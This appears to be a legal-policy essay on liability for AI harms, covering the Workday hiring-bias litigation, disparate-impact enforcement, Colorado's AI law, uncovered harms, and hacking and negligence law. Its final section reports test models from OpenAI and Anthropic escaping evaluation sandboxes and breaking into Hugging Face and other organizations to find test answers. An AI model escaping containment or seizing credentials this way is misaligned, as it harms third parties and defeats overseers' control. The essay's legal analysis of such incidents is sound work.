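Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and employers' agents, and it wasn't clear that a software vendor was any of these.

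Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him try again. That July, she decided that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't shown that it recruited candidates. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that Workday could still be an agent, because its customers had plausibly delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting this theory, and Seyfarth reports that the judge wanted to avoid loopholes in liability. Without the ruling, an employer could say it didn't know how the tool chose people, while the vendor could say it never rejected anyone.

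In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide collective action against Workday under the federal age discrimination law. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard the plaintiff had to meet as a low bar. More than 15,000 people have joined. Few would have sued alone, because each would have had to pay for experts and prove what the lost job was worth. The collective action has therefore greatly increased Workday's expected legal cost.

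Workday lost two more arguments in 2026:

- **California law.** On June 22, the judge let claims under California's employment discrimination law continue, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, note that Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. The California law has no damages caps like those in Title VII.
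- **Age.** Judge Lin had also ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, which some appeals courts have denied. On July 6, she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. On November 10, the company asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence whether or not an employer had switched on one of the disputed features, which 112 employers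 had done and nearly 500 had not. It also points out that the applicants' expert did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages. The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

The last of these arguments shows a weakness in any law that depends on measurement. An employer that never asks applicants their age can't calculate an impact ratio for older people, and neither can the applicants who sue it.

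### Testing for the lawyers

Workday publishes an AI fact sheet stating that it tests for bias, but the applicants can't see the results. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the test data. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Workday had told the court that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice and not business use, and that it had not given the data to any regulator. The judge also ruled that Workday didn't have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to obtain that data on demand, but she ordered the company to produce the workforce records it had prepared for federal agencies.

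The ruling has mixed effects on a vendor's incentives. A vendor may be more willing to look for bias if claimants can't use what it finds. But a vendor that wants to protect its results has reason to keep them with its lawyers and not share them with customers, regulators, or the engineers who could fix the tool.

The lawyers give employers different advice about testing. Maatman and colleagues recommend testing under the direction of counsel. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) recommends regular, well-documented testing, and contracts that give employers access to their own applicant data and the vendor's test results. It also warns that a claimant or enforcement agency may be able to infer disparate impact from an employer's failure to keep data on unequal effects.

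It is unknown how many employers have followed either recommendation, and there is no public evidence that Workday redesigned its tools because of the suit. The clearest effects so far are on contracts, records and who controls the tests.

### Did companies stop testing when the federal government retreated?

The federal government began to withdraw its support for disparate-impact testing in January 2025. President Trump revoked a 1965 executive order that required many federal contractors to analyze their hiring for unequal effects every year, and the EEOC took down its guidance on AI and the four-fifths rule. On April 23, Trump ordered all agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). The main regulator of national banks stopped examining lenders for disparate impact in July, and the EEOC closed its disparate-impact investigations in September. In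 December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. The department attacked the EEOC's guidelines in its June 2026 opinion.

A drop in bias audits or fairness staff after April 2025 would support the thesis, but there is no published count of either.

The best figures concern disclosure. Greaves found that the number of S&P 500 companies mentioning AI bias in their annual filings rose from 70 to 146 in a year, or from about 14% to 29% of the filings he examined. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* attributes the growth to lawsuits, since an automated system can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

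That explanation is plausible, but the count doesn't test the effect of the April order. Most large companies file their annual reports in February or March, so most of these reports probably came out before the order. About three-quarters of S&P 500 companies also expanded what they said about AI risks that year, so mentions of bias may have increased only because companies were saying more about AI risks in general.

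Even good data from after the order would be hard to interpret, because private suits like *Mobley* continue and states have added claims of their own:

- **California.** Rules in force since October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated hiring tools for four years, and make the quality of any bias testing relevant when an employer defends itself.
- **Illinois.** Since January 2026, using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion or firing has violated the state's civil rights law, and employers may not use zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, according to Legal 500.
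- **Connecticut.** Since October 2026, employers have been unable to use AI as a defense to a discrimination claim, Mills reports.

A national employer would find it awkward to test its software only for applicants in these states, so it might keep testing everywhere. Employers may also expect a later administration to resume enforcement.

A decline in testing would be ambiguous too. Many companies cut diversity programs in 2025 because the administration threatened to treat some of them as illegal discrimination, and a company might have stopped testing for the same reason. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that an employer can commit disparate treatment by throwing out a test's results because of the race of those who passed, unless it has strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. An employer that finds a low ratio can therefore face legal risk whether or not it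 acts.

A better test would compare former federal contractors with other employers. In January 2025, contractors lost a specific duty to measure their hiring, while the state laws applied to both groups. If contractors cut back on testing much more than other employers, that would be strong evidence that the duty had led them to test more.

### Colorado drops its duty to prevent bias

Colorado came closer than any other state to making companies look for algorithmic bias. Its 2024 AI law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Users would have had to run risk management programs, assess each system's impact and report any discrimination they found to the attorney general within 90 days. The legislature delayed the law's start to June 30, 2026, but it never took effect.

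On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block the law. xAI argued, among other things, that the law was too vague and would violate its right to free speech by forcing it to change Grok's training. The federal government joined the suit on April 24, and the Justice Department (2026) argued that requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Its complaint, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, predicted that companies would adjust their systems until the differences between groups disappeared.

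The argument has some force when a company aims only to improve a ratio, because the quickest way to do so may be to favor people by race or sex. It is much weaker when applied to the duty to assess a system, because a company can remove a useless question from a screening test without favoring anyone.

Colorado's governor signed a law replacing the Colorado AI Act on May 14. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the remaining duties. Companies must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. After a rejection, companies must explain the system's role within 30 days, correct wrong personal data on request and, where commercially reasonable, offer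 a human review. They don't have to correct the system's scores or predictions.

The new law could still affect who pays for biased hiring tools. If a claimant wins a discrimination case under existing Colorado law, the court divides liability between the developer and the employer according to fault. The new law also voids contract terms that shift one side's liability for its own discrimination to the other, so a developer can't rely on an employer's promise to cover the cost.

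Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticizes the law for not letting private parties sue and for exempting many industries.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the state can't enforce it yet. xAI and Colorado agreed to pause their case in April, and the court's order also covers the replacement law. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts final rules to ask for an injunction. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing on the draft rules for October 26, and by mid-November xAI had not filed its request. The attorney general can't pursue violations that occur before the court rules on that request or in the 14 days after the ruling, so a company that ignores the law in January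 may never face a penalty for it.

### Unfairness that the ratio can't show

Anti-discrimination statutes protect only the groups they name. Federal law generally doesn't prohibit discrimination against people for being poor, attending an obscure college or taking several years off work. A claimant can sometimes bring a case by showing that an unprotected trait is a proxy for a protected one. One of the applicants suing Workday alleges that hiring algorithms can treat medical leave as a sign of illness, so a career gap could fall under disability law. Someone who took the same time off to travel couldn't make that argument.

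The law also leaves out tools that treat everyone equally badly, which is a more serious gap when employers share software. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants at random. If they decide separately, an applicant has about a one in 1,000 chance of losing all ten jobs. If they all use the same model and it gives each applicant the same score everywhere, the chance is one in two. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that arbitrary decisions become a moral problem when they shut the same people out of many opportunities. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, although they configure it differently and many have not switched on its AI features. An impact ratio can't detect this kind of repeated rejection if the people affected are spread evenly across protected groups.

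Anti-discrimination law usually doesn't cover bias in ordinary chatbot conversations either. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots what salary to request in a job negotiation and changed only the sex of the person asking. In one case, a model suggested $400,000 to a man and $280,000 to a woman with the same background. An employer that paid them differently because of their sex would break federal law. A company whose chatbot only gives advice is not their employer, and the woman may never learn that the man got a higher figure.

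Some developers test for this kind of bias anyway. In October 2024, OpenAI published a study of whether ChatGPT's answers changed with the user's name, and reported that harmful stereotypes were rare. No disparate-impact claim required the study, so it counts against the strict claim that companies attend only to the risks the law makes them attend to. But OpenAI chose what to measure and which results to publish, and nobody outside the company could have forced it to run the study or publish the results.

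## Which AI failures have no legal home?

Failures that give nobody a legal claim rarely appear in court records, so researchers have looked for them by comparing lawsuits and government policy with lists of harms that AI has caused or might cause.

### What reaches a federal court

For *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) searched a government archive for federal court opinions that mention artificial intelligence in their first ten pages. They found 727, issued between 2006 and April 2026. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute. The team developed a set of topics using small batches of the remaining 559 and had OpenAI's GPT-5 label the rest.

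Of the 559 opinions, 217 concern the use of AI in legal proceedings, often because someone had filed a document written by a chatbot. Another 135 concern intellectual property, 86 consumer protection, 43 data protection, 38 harmful conduct such as negligence, 22 discrimination and 18 competition. Many of these disputes have little to do with harm to the public. In 57 of the intellectual property opinions, for example, one owner of AI technology was suing another.

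The researchers then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. Discrimination accounts for 147 incidents, or 15% of the total, but only 22 (6%) of the 342 opinions left after excluding those on legal proceedings. Privacy accounts for 8% of incidents and 43 (13%) of the same 342 opinions. Privacy's larger share of the opinions fits the thesis, because people can often collect fixed damages for a privacy violation. Of the 25 opinions on biometric technology, 23 were about privacy, and the Illinois biometric law came up repeatedly.

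Yu and Hutson partly blame the shortage of discrimination cases on the need to prove intent. Constitutional claims do require proof of intent, but Title VII also allows disparate-impact claims, which don't. In hiring cases, getting evidence from an employer or vendor is probably a bigger obstacle.

Two large groups of incidents have no clear counterpart among the court topics: 261 failures of AI systems to work safely or reliably (26% of incidents) and 84 cases of disinformation, surveillance and mass influence (8.5%). But the victims of these incidents may still have had a claim, because lawyers sort cases by the legal wrong, not by what the technology did. For instance, passengers suing Uber over sexual assaults allege that its model rated a ride as high-risk and that the company neither warned the passenger nor changed the driver. The study counts that case under harmful conduct, although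 it could also be called a system failure.

People can also sue over disinformation under laws written for other problems. After a political consultant used automated phone calls with an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting, the League of Women Voters sued under a federal law on such calls. That law would not have applied if the consultant had posted the recording online.

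The topics the researchers had to drop are better evidence of missing legal claims. They started from law professor Ryan Calo's list of AI policy problems, which included safety certification and the loss of jobs to machines. They found no litigation about certification and too few cases about job losses to keep that category.

These comparisons are rough. A single person matched the incident types to the court topics, and the database depends on what journalists choose to report. Cases that settle early or go to private arbitration may never produce an opinion. The study also leaves out state courts, which are handling most of the suits over chatbots and suicide, so it probably understates how often people sue over unsafe systems.

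### What federal policy covers

Legislators and agencies have also paid much more attention to some AI risks than to others. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never became law. An AI model had rated how thoroughly each document dealt with each of 24 risks. Coverage counted as detailed only if the document set out specific measures against the risk, usually in a paragraph or more.

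| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses | 332 | 73 (22%) |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 (40%) |
| Unreliable systems | 261 | 71 (27%) |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 (16%) |
| Privacy | 184 | 48 (26%) |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 (43%) |
| Polluted information | 41 | 12 (29%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 (26%) |
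| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 (19%) |
| Concentrated power | 21 | 1 (5%) |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 (11%) |
| AI welfare | 0 | 0 |

Hung and colleagues suggest that risks get more attention, and probably more detailed coverage, when they fit an established regulatory category such as privacy or security. The coverage of discrimination partly supports this idea. Few documents mention discrimination, but those that do are unusually likely to discuss it in detail.

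Other figures don't fit the idea that existing law steers attention. Competitive dynamics, the risk that rivals rush out unsafe systems, appears in 251 documents even though no established body of law deals with it. Concern about competition with China may explain this better. Of the documents that mention privacy, 26% cover it in detail, the same share as for AI pursuing its own goals. The figure for AI pursuing its own goals is based on only ten detailed documents, so a few more or fewer would change it noticeably. Still, there is no sign here that privacy's long legal history leads to more detailed rules.

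These data also can't show whether a risk has a legal home, because they exclude general laws such as Title VII. Congress may have less reason to write about a risk that an older law already covers, so a low count could even mean the risk is well covered.

*AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reviews telecommunications, cybersecurity, data protection and AI rules from ten countries, including older laws. It finds that most address attacks and data breaches, with little about bias, unexplainable decisions or model drift. This supports the idea that regulators stay with familiar categories, but it partly reflects which laws the researchers chose, since a cybersecurity law will naturally be about cybersecurity. If a drifting model took down a phone network, customers might still have a claim under their contracts.

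Experts expect severe harm from some of the neglected risks. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate the same 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They answered anonymously in three rounds and could change their ratings after reading one another's reasons. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. On average, they estimated an 18% chance that concentrated power would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures. Only 21 of the 684 federal documents mention concentrated power.

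The experts may be too pessimistic. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They could count as a catastrophe more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They also rated only the risks in their own fields, which may have made those risks seem more important. Even so, their ratings are the closest we have to a common scale for comparing the harms.

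Saeri and colleagues also found that the experts considered AI users and the public most vulnerable to these risks, but general-purpose AI developers and governments most responsible for reducing them. Liability can reduce that mismatch only where someone has a legal claim.

### Eleven failures and four bodies of law

The ratings below come from applying the four-part test for a legal home to eleven failures under US law. "Full" means the people harmed or a regulator can normally bring a claim. "Partial" means they can do so only in some circumstances, or would have to rely on a theory courts haven't settled. The consumer protection column covers only whether the failure itself could be unfair, because a company could break consumer protection law by advertising falsely about any of these failures.

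| Failure | Privacy | Product liability | Consumer protection | Anti-discrimination | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking voiceprints without consent | Full | None | Partial | None | Nothing in Illinois; in most other states, a private right to sue |
| Rejecting qualified women far more often than men | None | None | Partial | Full | Nothing, though proof can be expensive |
| Rejecting good applicants at random | Partial | None | Partial | None | A general duty to judge applicants well |
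| Making users emotionally dependent | None | Partial | Partial | None | An injury that courts readily recognize |
| Nearly causing a disaster | None | None | Partial | None | An injury |
| Weakening people's skills | None | None | None | None | A recognized injury and proof of its cause |
| Polluting public information | None | None | None | None | A claimant with a loss of their own |
| Harm from several AI agents interacting | None | Partial | None | None | Proof of which company caused it |
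| Replacing workers | None | None | None | Partial | A duty to keep workers |
| Concentrating power | None | None | None | None | A duty not to become too powerful |
| Harm larger than any company could pay for | None | Partial | Partial | None | Enough money to compensate the victims |

Lawyers could reasonably disagree with some of these ratings. The near disaster is rated "partial" because the FTC can act against a practice that is *likely* to cause substantial injury. Replacing workers is also rated "partial" because an employer can't use automation to get rid of its older staff.

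Other bodies of law fill some of the gaps. A person can sue for defamation over a false statement about them, and a business can write protections into its contracts. Competition law forbids companies from unfairly shutting out rivals, but a company that becomes dominant by building the best AI has generally done nothing illegal.

### No injury that a court will recognize

Usually, nobody has a legal claim if a dangerous mistake causes no injury, as with the lethal drug advice that every user ignored. Yu and Hutson note that courts are therefore poor at preventing new kinds of accidents.

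A credit bureau wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other criminals. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that, under the federal rule on standing, only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could sue in federal court for damages over the false label.

Emotional harm is harder to sue over than physical harm. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions (2025)* considers a companion chatbot that isolates its user and causes depression or anxiety. The user would have to show that the company knowingly ignored an obvious risk of severe emotional harm and behaved in a way that no civilized community would tolerate. Few ordinary design choices would meet that standard. The suits over suicide are stronger partly because every court recognizes death as an injury.

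The law may not treat a gradual loss of skill as an injury. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish clinics became worse at finding precancerous growths on their own after the clinics started using AI. The share of colonoscopies without AI in which they found at least one growth fell from 28% to 22%. A patient might be able to sue the doctor or clinic over a missed growth, so clinics have some reason to maintain their doctors' skills. But the doctors would have no obvious claim against the AI vendor for losing those skills, so the vendor has little legal reason to design its product to preserve them.

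### Harm that is spread thin or hard to trace

If AI fills the internet with plausible nonsense, everyone has to spend a little more time checking what they read. Federal courts generally won't hear a complaint about an injury that everyone shares in the same way, because they consider it a matter for elected officials.

Class actions can make small claims worth bringing. Yu and Hutson counted 37 class actions, 25 of which relied on consumer protection statutes. Class actions work best when a company did the same thing to everyone, such as placing illegal calls to them. Readers of polluted information have seen different falsehoods and believed them to different degrees, so a judge would probably refuse to treat them as one class.

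Anti-discrimination law doesn't fit this harm either. *Epistemic Subordination (2026)* argues that generative AI treats the majority culture's way of understanding the world as the default. A court can examine a hiring test by comparing who passed and who failed. But a chatbot that gives millions of people a slightly narrower account of history doesn't pass or fail anyone, so a claimant has no outcomes to compare.

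*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI policy in North Carolina, found a similar difference between harms with clear victims and harms without them. The state's documents dealt most directly with harm to children. The people the researchers spoke to talked most about unequal access to AI, especially for rural communities, older people and small businesses. This problem is more diffuse, and people left out of a technology rarely have a legal claim.

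Even a serious injury can be impossible to trace. Suppose that 1,000 patients a year would refuse an effective treatment in any case, and that medical myths written by AI raise the number to 1,500. The chance that the myths changed any one patient's decision is

> extra cases ÷ all cases = 500 ÷ 1,500 = 33%

American courts usually require a claimant to show a probability above 50% that the defendant caused the injury. The myths harmed 500 of the 1,500 patients, so the probability for each patient is 33%, and all 1,500 would lose if they had no other evidence. If 2,100 patients had refused, 1,100 of them because of the myths, the probability would be 52% and every patient could win, including the 1,000 who would have refused anyway. A company that expected to stay below the threshold would save nothing in damages by reducing the harm.

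The patients would also have to find out whose model wrote the myths they had read. With many models in use and text constantly copied from site to site, that may be harder than proving the myths changed their minds.

### Nobody with a duty to prevent it

Some people can show exactly how AI harmed them but can't identify anyone who had a legal duty to protect them. A translator who loses her job to software knows what she lost, but in most of the United States an employer can dismiss workers for almost any reason that isn't specifically illegal.

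A legal duty can depend on who uses the system. People whom Michigan's MiDAS program automatically accused of unemployment fraud could argue that their right to due process had been violated, because the government must give people a fair procedure before it takes away their benefits. A private employer that rejects applicants by mistake owes them no such procedure.

When AI agents from several companies interact, they may cause harm even though each company behaved reasonably. Something similar happened in the stock market on May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators traced much of the fall to one fund's automated selling program and the fast reactions of other firms' programs, though prosecutors later charged a London trader over fake orders too. The exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices. Investors whose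 sales were at bad but less extreme prices had no obvious company to sue.

AI agents can't be defendants. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that AI systems are legally objects wherever courts or legislators have decided the question. When an object causes harm, courts look for a responsible person or company, as they do when a dog bites someone. As AI systems become more independent and less predictable, it may be harder to find someone who can fairly be held responsible for what they do.

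Because AI systems are legally objects, they can't bring claims either, even if it is possible to mistreat them. None of the federal documents mentions such mistreatment. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues had trouble rating it because the survey's severity scale covered harm to people and institutions, not to AI.

### Harm too large to pay for

A company whose AI helped someone start a pandemic might face valid claims for wrongful death, but even the richest company could pay only a small part of them. This is an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem, in which a defendant can't pay the damages it owes.

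Tran sorts AI harms by how complex they are and how quickly someone has to respond. Private insurers can usually handle simple harms with clear victims. Governments have often had to step in for larger accidents, as they have with nuclear power. Tran also considers *liability channeling*, which makes one party responsible no matter who else contributed. Under international nuclear treaties, for example, the operator of a plant is liable for an accident even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. A similar rule for AI would spare victims from working out which of several companies was at fault.

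Nuclear law also shows the limits of such a system. The United States caps the industry's liability for a single accident at roughly $16 billion, which plant owners cover through insurance and shared payments. Saeri and colleagues' threshold for catastrophic financial losses is more than six times that amount. A cap can also make companies less careful, because they don't pay for any harm above it. Tran questions whether governments should use public money to cover the rest, since AI doesn't always provide a public benefit comparable to that of vaccines or energy.

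If nobody could pay for the damage from a disaster, the law has to prevent the disaster. A court order can do that even when a company has little money. Four nonprofits trying to halt frontier AI development ask for such orders in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), citing intrusions by escaped AI agents in July 2026.

### Do companies mention these failures?

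If legal claims steer companies' attention, companies should rarely mention failures that no legal claim covers. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues tested something close to this in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). They matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings that the companies involved made before and after each incident. They counted an incident as missed if the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before or after it.

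Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies missed 98% of incidents involving disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem, or concentrated power, but only 33% of system failures, such as crashes and wrong answers. The gap was almost as large among companies involved in both kinds of incident, so it doesn't simply reflect which companies caused which harms. The researchers explain that harm to the public at large rarely gives any individual a legal claim. They also found that companies missed 42% of fraud incidents, and note that the law largely shields online platforms from liability for other people's scams.

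Privacy and discrimination fit the thesis less well, because companies missed more than half of those incidents even though the legal claims are well established. Companies missed a smaller share of system failures, perhaps because these directly cost them money. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in a broad category of safety problems and failures, the relevant passages described harm only to the company.

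Legal claims also don't easily explain the change over time. Companies missed 85% of incidents involving discriminatory or toxic treatment of social groups before 2024 but only 3% since then, even though federal enforcement against discrimination weakened during much of the later period. Disclosure of many AI risks rose together after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that general attention to AI mattered more than any single law. But that attention hardly changed how often companies missed harms to society, which was still 96% of the time after 2024.

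These results support a limited version of the thesis. Companies rarely disclose a harm that doesn't hurt their business, and the lack of a legal claim is one reason a harm may not hurt it. But a clear claim doesn't guarantee disclosure, and a company may disclose a failure that hurts its business even if no one can sue.

### Could courts fill the gaps, and should they?

General tort law, which includes negligence, has adapted to new technology before. In the early 20th century, people injured by a defective product usually couldn't sue the manufacturer if they had bought it from someone else. New York's highest court abandoned that rule in 1916, in a case about a Buick whose wooden wheel had collapsed. Courts could similarly decide that a model's developer owes a duty to people harmed by products that other companies build on the model.

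Judges have also allowed lawsuits when victims couldn't prove which company had harmed them. In 1980, California's highest court heard a case about a drug that had caused cancer in the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. Many of the daughters couldn't tell which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court let them sue the main manufacturers, each of which would pay according to its share of the market. That worked because the pills all had the same formula. Chatbots differ, so a court might hesitate to make a careful developer pay for what a careless developer's model wrote.

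States can sometimes sue over harm spread across the whole population. They accused opioid companies of causing a public nuisance and won settlements worth tens of billions of dollars. But Oklahoma's highest court rejected this argument in 2021 because it thought the state had stretched nuisance law too far. Florida is now making a similar claim against OpenAI.

Alexander and colleagues accept that courts may be able to manage today's liability cases while treating AI as an object, but expect more serious trouble from future systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in the second *International AI Safety Report*. They write that victims can already use tort and contract law, but may struggle to trace the harm or to work out which of several companies is responsible. The law seems most likely to adapt where someone has suffered a serious injury and the only question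 is who should pay, as with some multi-agent accidents. It is much less likely to adapt to lost skills or polluted information, because a court would first have to invent a new kind of injury.

Some gaps are deliberate, such as the one Congress created with Section 230. In *Force v. Facebook*, a federal appeals court relied on that law to reject claims that Facebook's algorithms had recommended content linked to terrorist attacks, without deciding whether the algorithms had caused any harm. Free speech law also protects many false statements, because the Supreme Court has been unwilling to let the government decide what is true.

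In North Carolina, House Bill 934 would shield AI developers from some liability when a professional uses their tools. Only the developer could correct a tool's mistake for everyone, though a supporter of the bill could argue that a doctor can check an AI's advice and that the patient can still sue the doctor. A separate bill, Senate Bill 735, would not give individuals a general right to sue. *Between Niti and Nyaya* reports that neither bill has moved forward since 2025.

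The case for leaving a gap is strongest for job losses. *LLM Harms (2025)* describes an analysis of 15 million US job advertisements showing that demand had already fallen for the tasks most exposed to generative AI. It also cites research suggesting that AI could create more jobs than it destroys if governments steer it toward helping workers. An employer that had to compensate everyone a machine replaced might not buy it, even if the machine made medicine or food much cheaper. Unemployment insurance and training can help displaced workers without making it illegal to be more efficient.

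A deliberate gap in liability affects a company's expected legal costs in the same way as an accidental one. If legislators decide that nobody should be able to sue over lost jobs or polluted information, they can't expect the threat of lawsuits to make companies prevent those harms.

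## What law applies when an AI agent breaks into another company?

The intrusions that the four nonprofits cite in their suit happened during safety tests. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking skills had left their closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to the test. They obtained some private data and internal credentials, and used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on July 16. According to OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its security staff connected the intrusion to its own models on July 20.

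OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations, starting in April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic had incorrectly told the models that they had no internet access. The two organizations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

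### A hacking law that requires intent

If an OpenAI employee had done the same thing to Hugging Face, prosecutors could have charged them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Victims can also sue, and Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) discusses the requirements. One common route is to show at least $5,000 in losses, which Hugging Face could probably do with the cost of its investigation alone. Intent would be much harder to show, because nobody at OpenAI told the models to enter Hugging Face.

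Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest a way around this. They argue that switching off a capable model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to the outside world could be reckless, and one part of the act covers people who recklessly cause damage. But that part still requires the access itself to be intentional, even if the damage is only reckless.

Their two precedents have the same weakness, which is that the software was meant to reach the machines it affected. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose program had got into university, government and military computers. The program spread by itself, but Morris had written it to enter other people's computers. In the second case, Porsche allegedly damaged cars with a software update that it had sent to them on purpose. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted its models to break only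 into targets inside the test, which it was free to attack.

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) applies this doctrine to a company that gives a capable agent a vague goal and avoids asking how the agent achieves it. The firm considers intent much harder to prove when an agent does something its developer could not have anticipated, unless there were earlier warnings.

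OpenAI did have warnings. It acknowledges that one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. Failing to act on a warning is usually carelessness, however, and the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the earlier signs were. The law professor Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*

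### What Amazon v. Perplexity decided

On August 4, 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on how the 1986 act applies to AI agents. Perplexity makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon tried to block the assistant, told Perplexity to stop, and then sued. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued, but the appeals court canceled that order.

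As Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains, the court found that Perplexity probably had not "accessed" Amazon's computers. The assistant runs in a browser on the user's machine. It sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but those servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with a tool. It added that the act concerns access by a person, however advanced the tool, and that judges should read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

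The court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" and to how this assistant interacts with Amazon. It did not set general rules for AI agents or decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. At the hearing, one judge had asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a Reuters report that Stockopedia republished. The court decided the case on access, so it left that question open.

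Unlike in the Amazon case, no customer sent OpenAI's models to Hugging Face in the July intrusions, so there is no user whom a court could treat as the person who gained access. If a tool can't access a computer in the legal sense, either OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's systems or nobody did. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI did, since the models were running on OpenAI's systems, but it would still have to prove intent.

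The ruling may change how companies build agents without making the agents safer. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit. A company could follow this advice by moving part of its software onto customers' machines, but its agent would be just as likely to access systems it shouldn't.

### Could Hugging Face sue for negligence?

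A negligence claim doesn't require intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, broke that duty and caused damage that the law recognizes.

OpenAI's own account would help prove that the company was careless. It already monitored the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the models in this test. It found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the test. A jury could conclude that OpenAI had suitable precautions and didn't use them. Courts can also sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as the law professor Anat Lior points out in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).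 If a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, the victim may not need to explain what happened inside its software.

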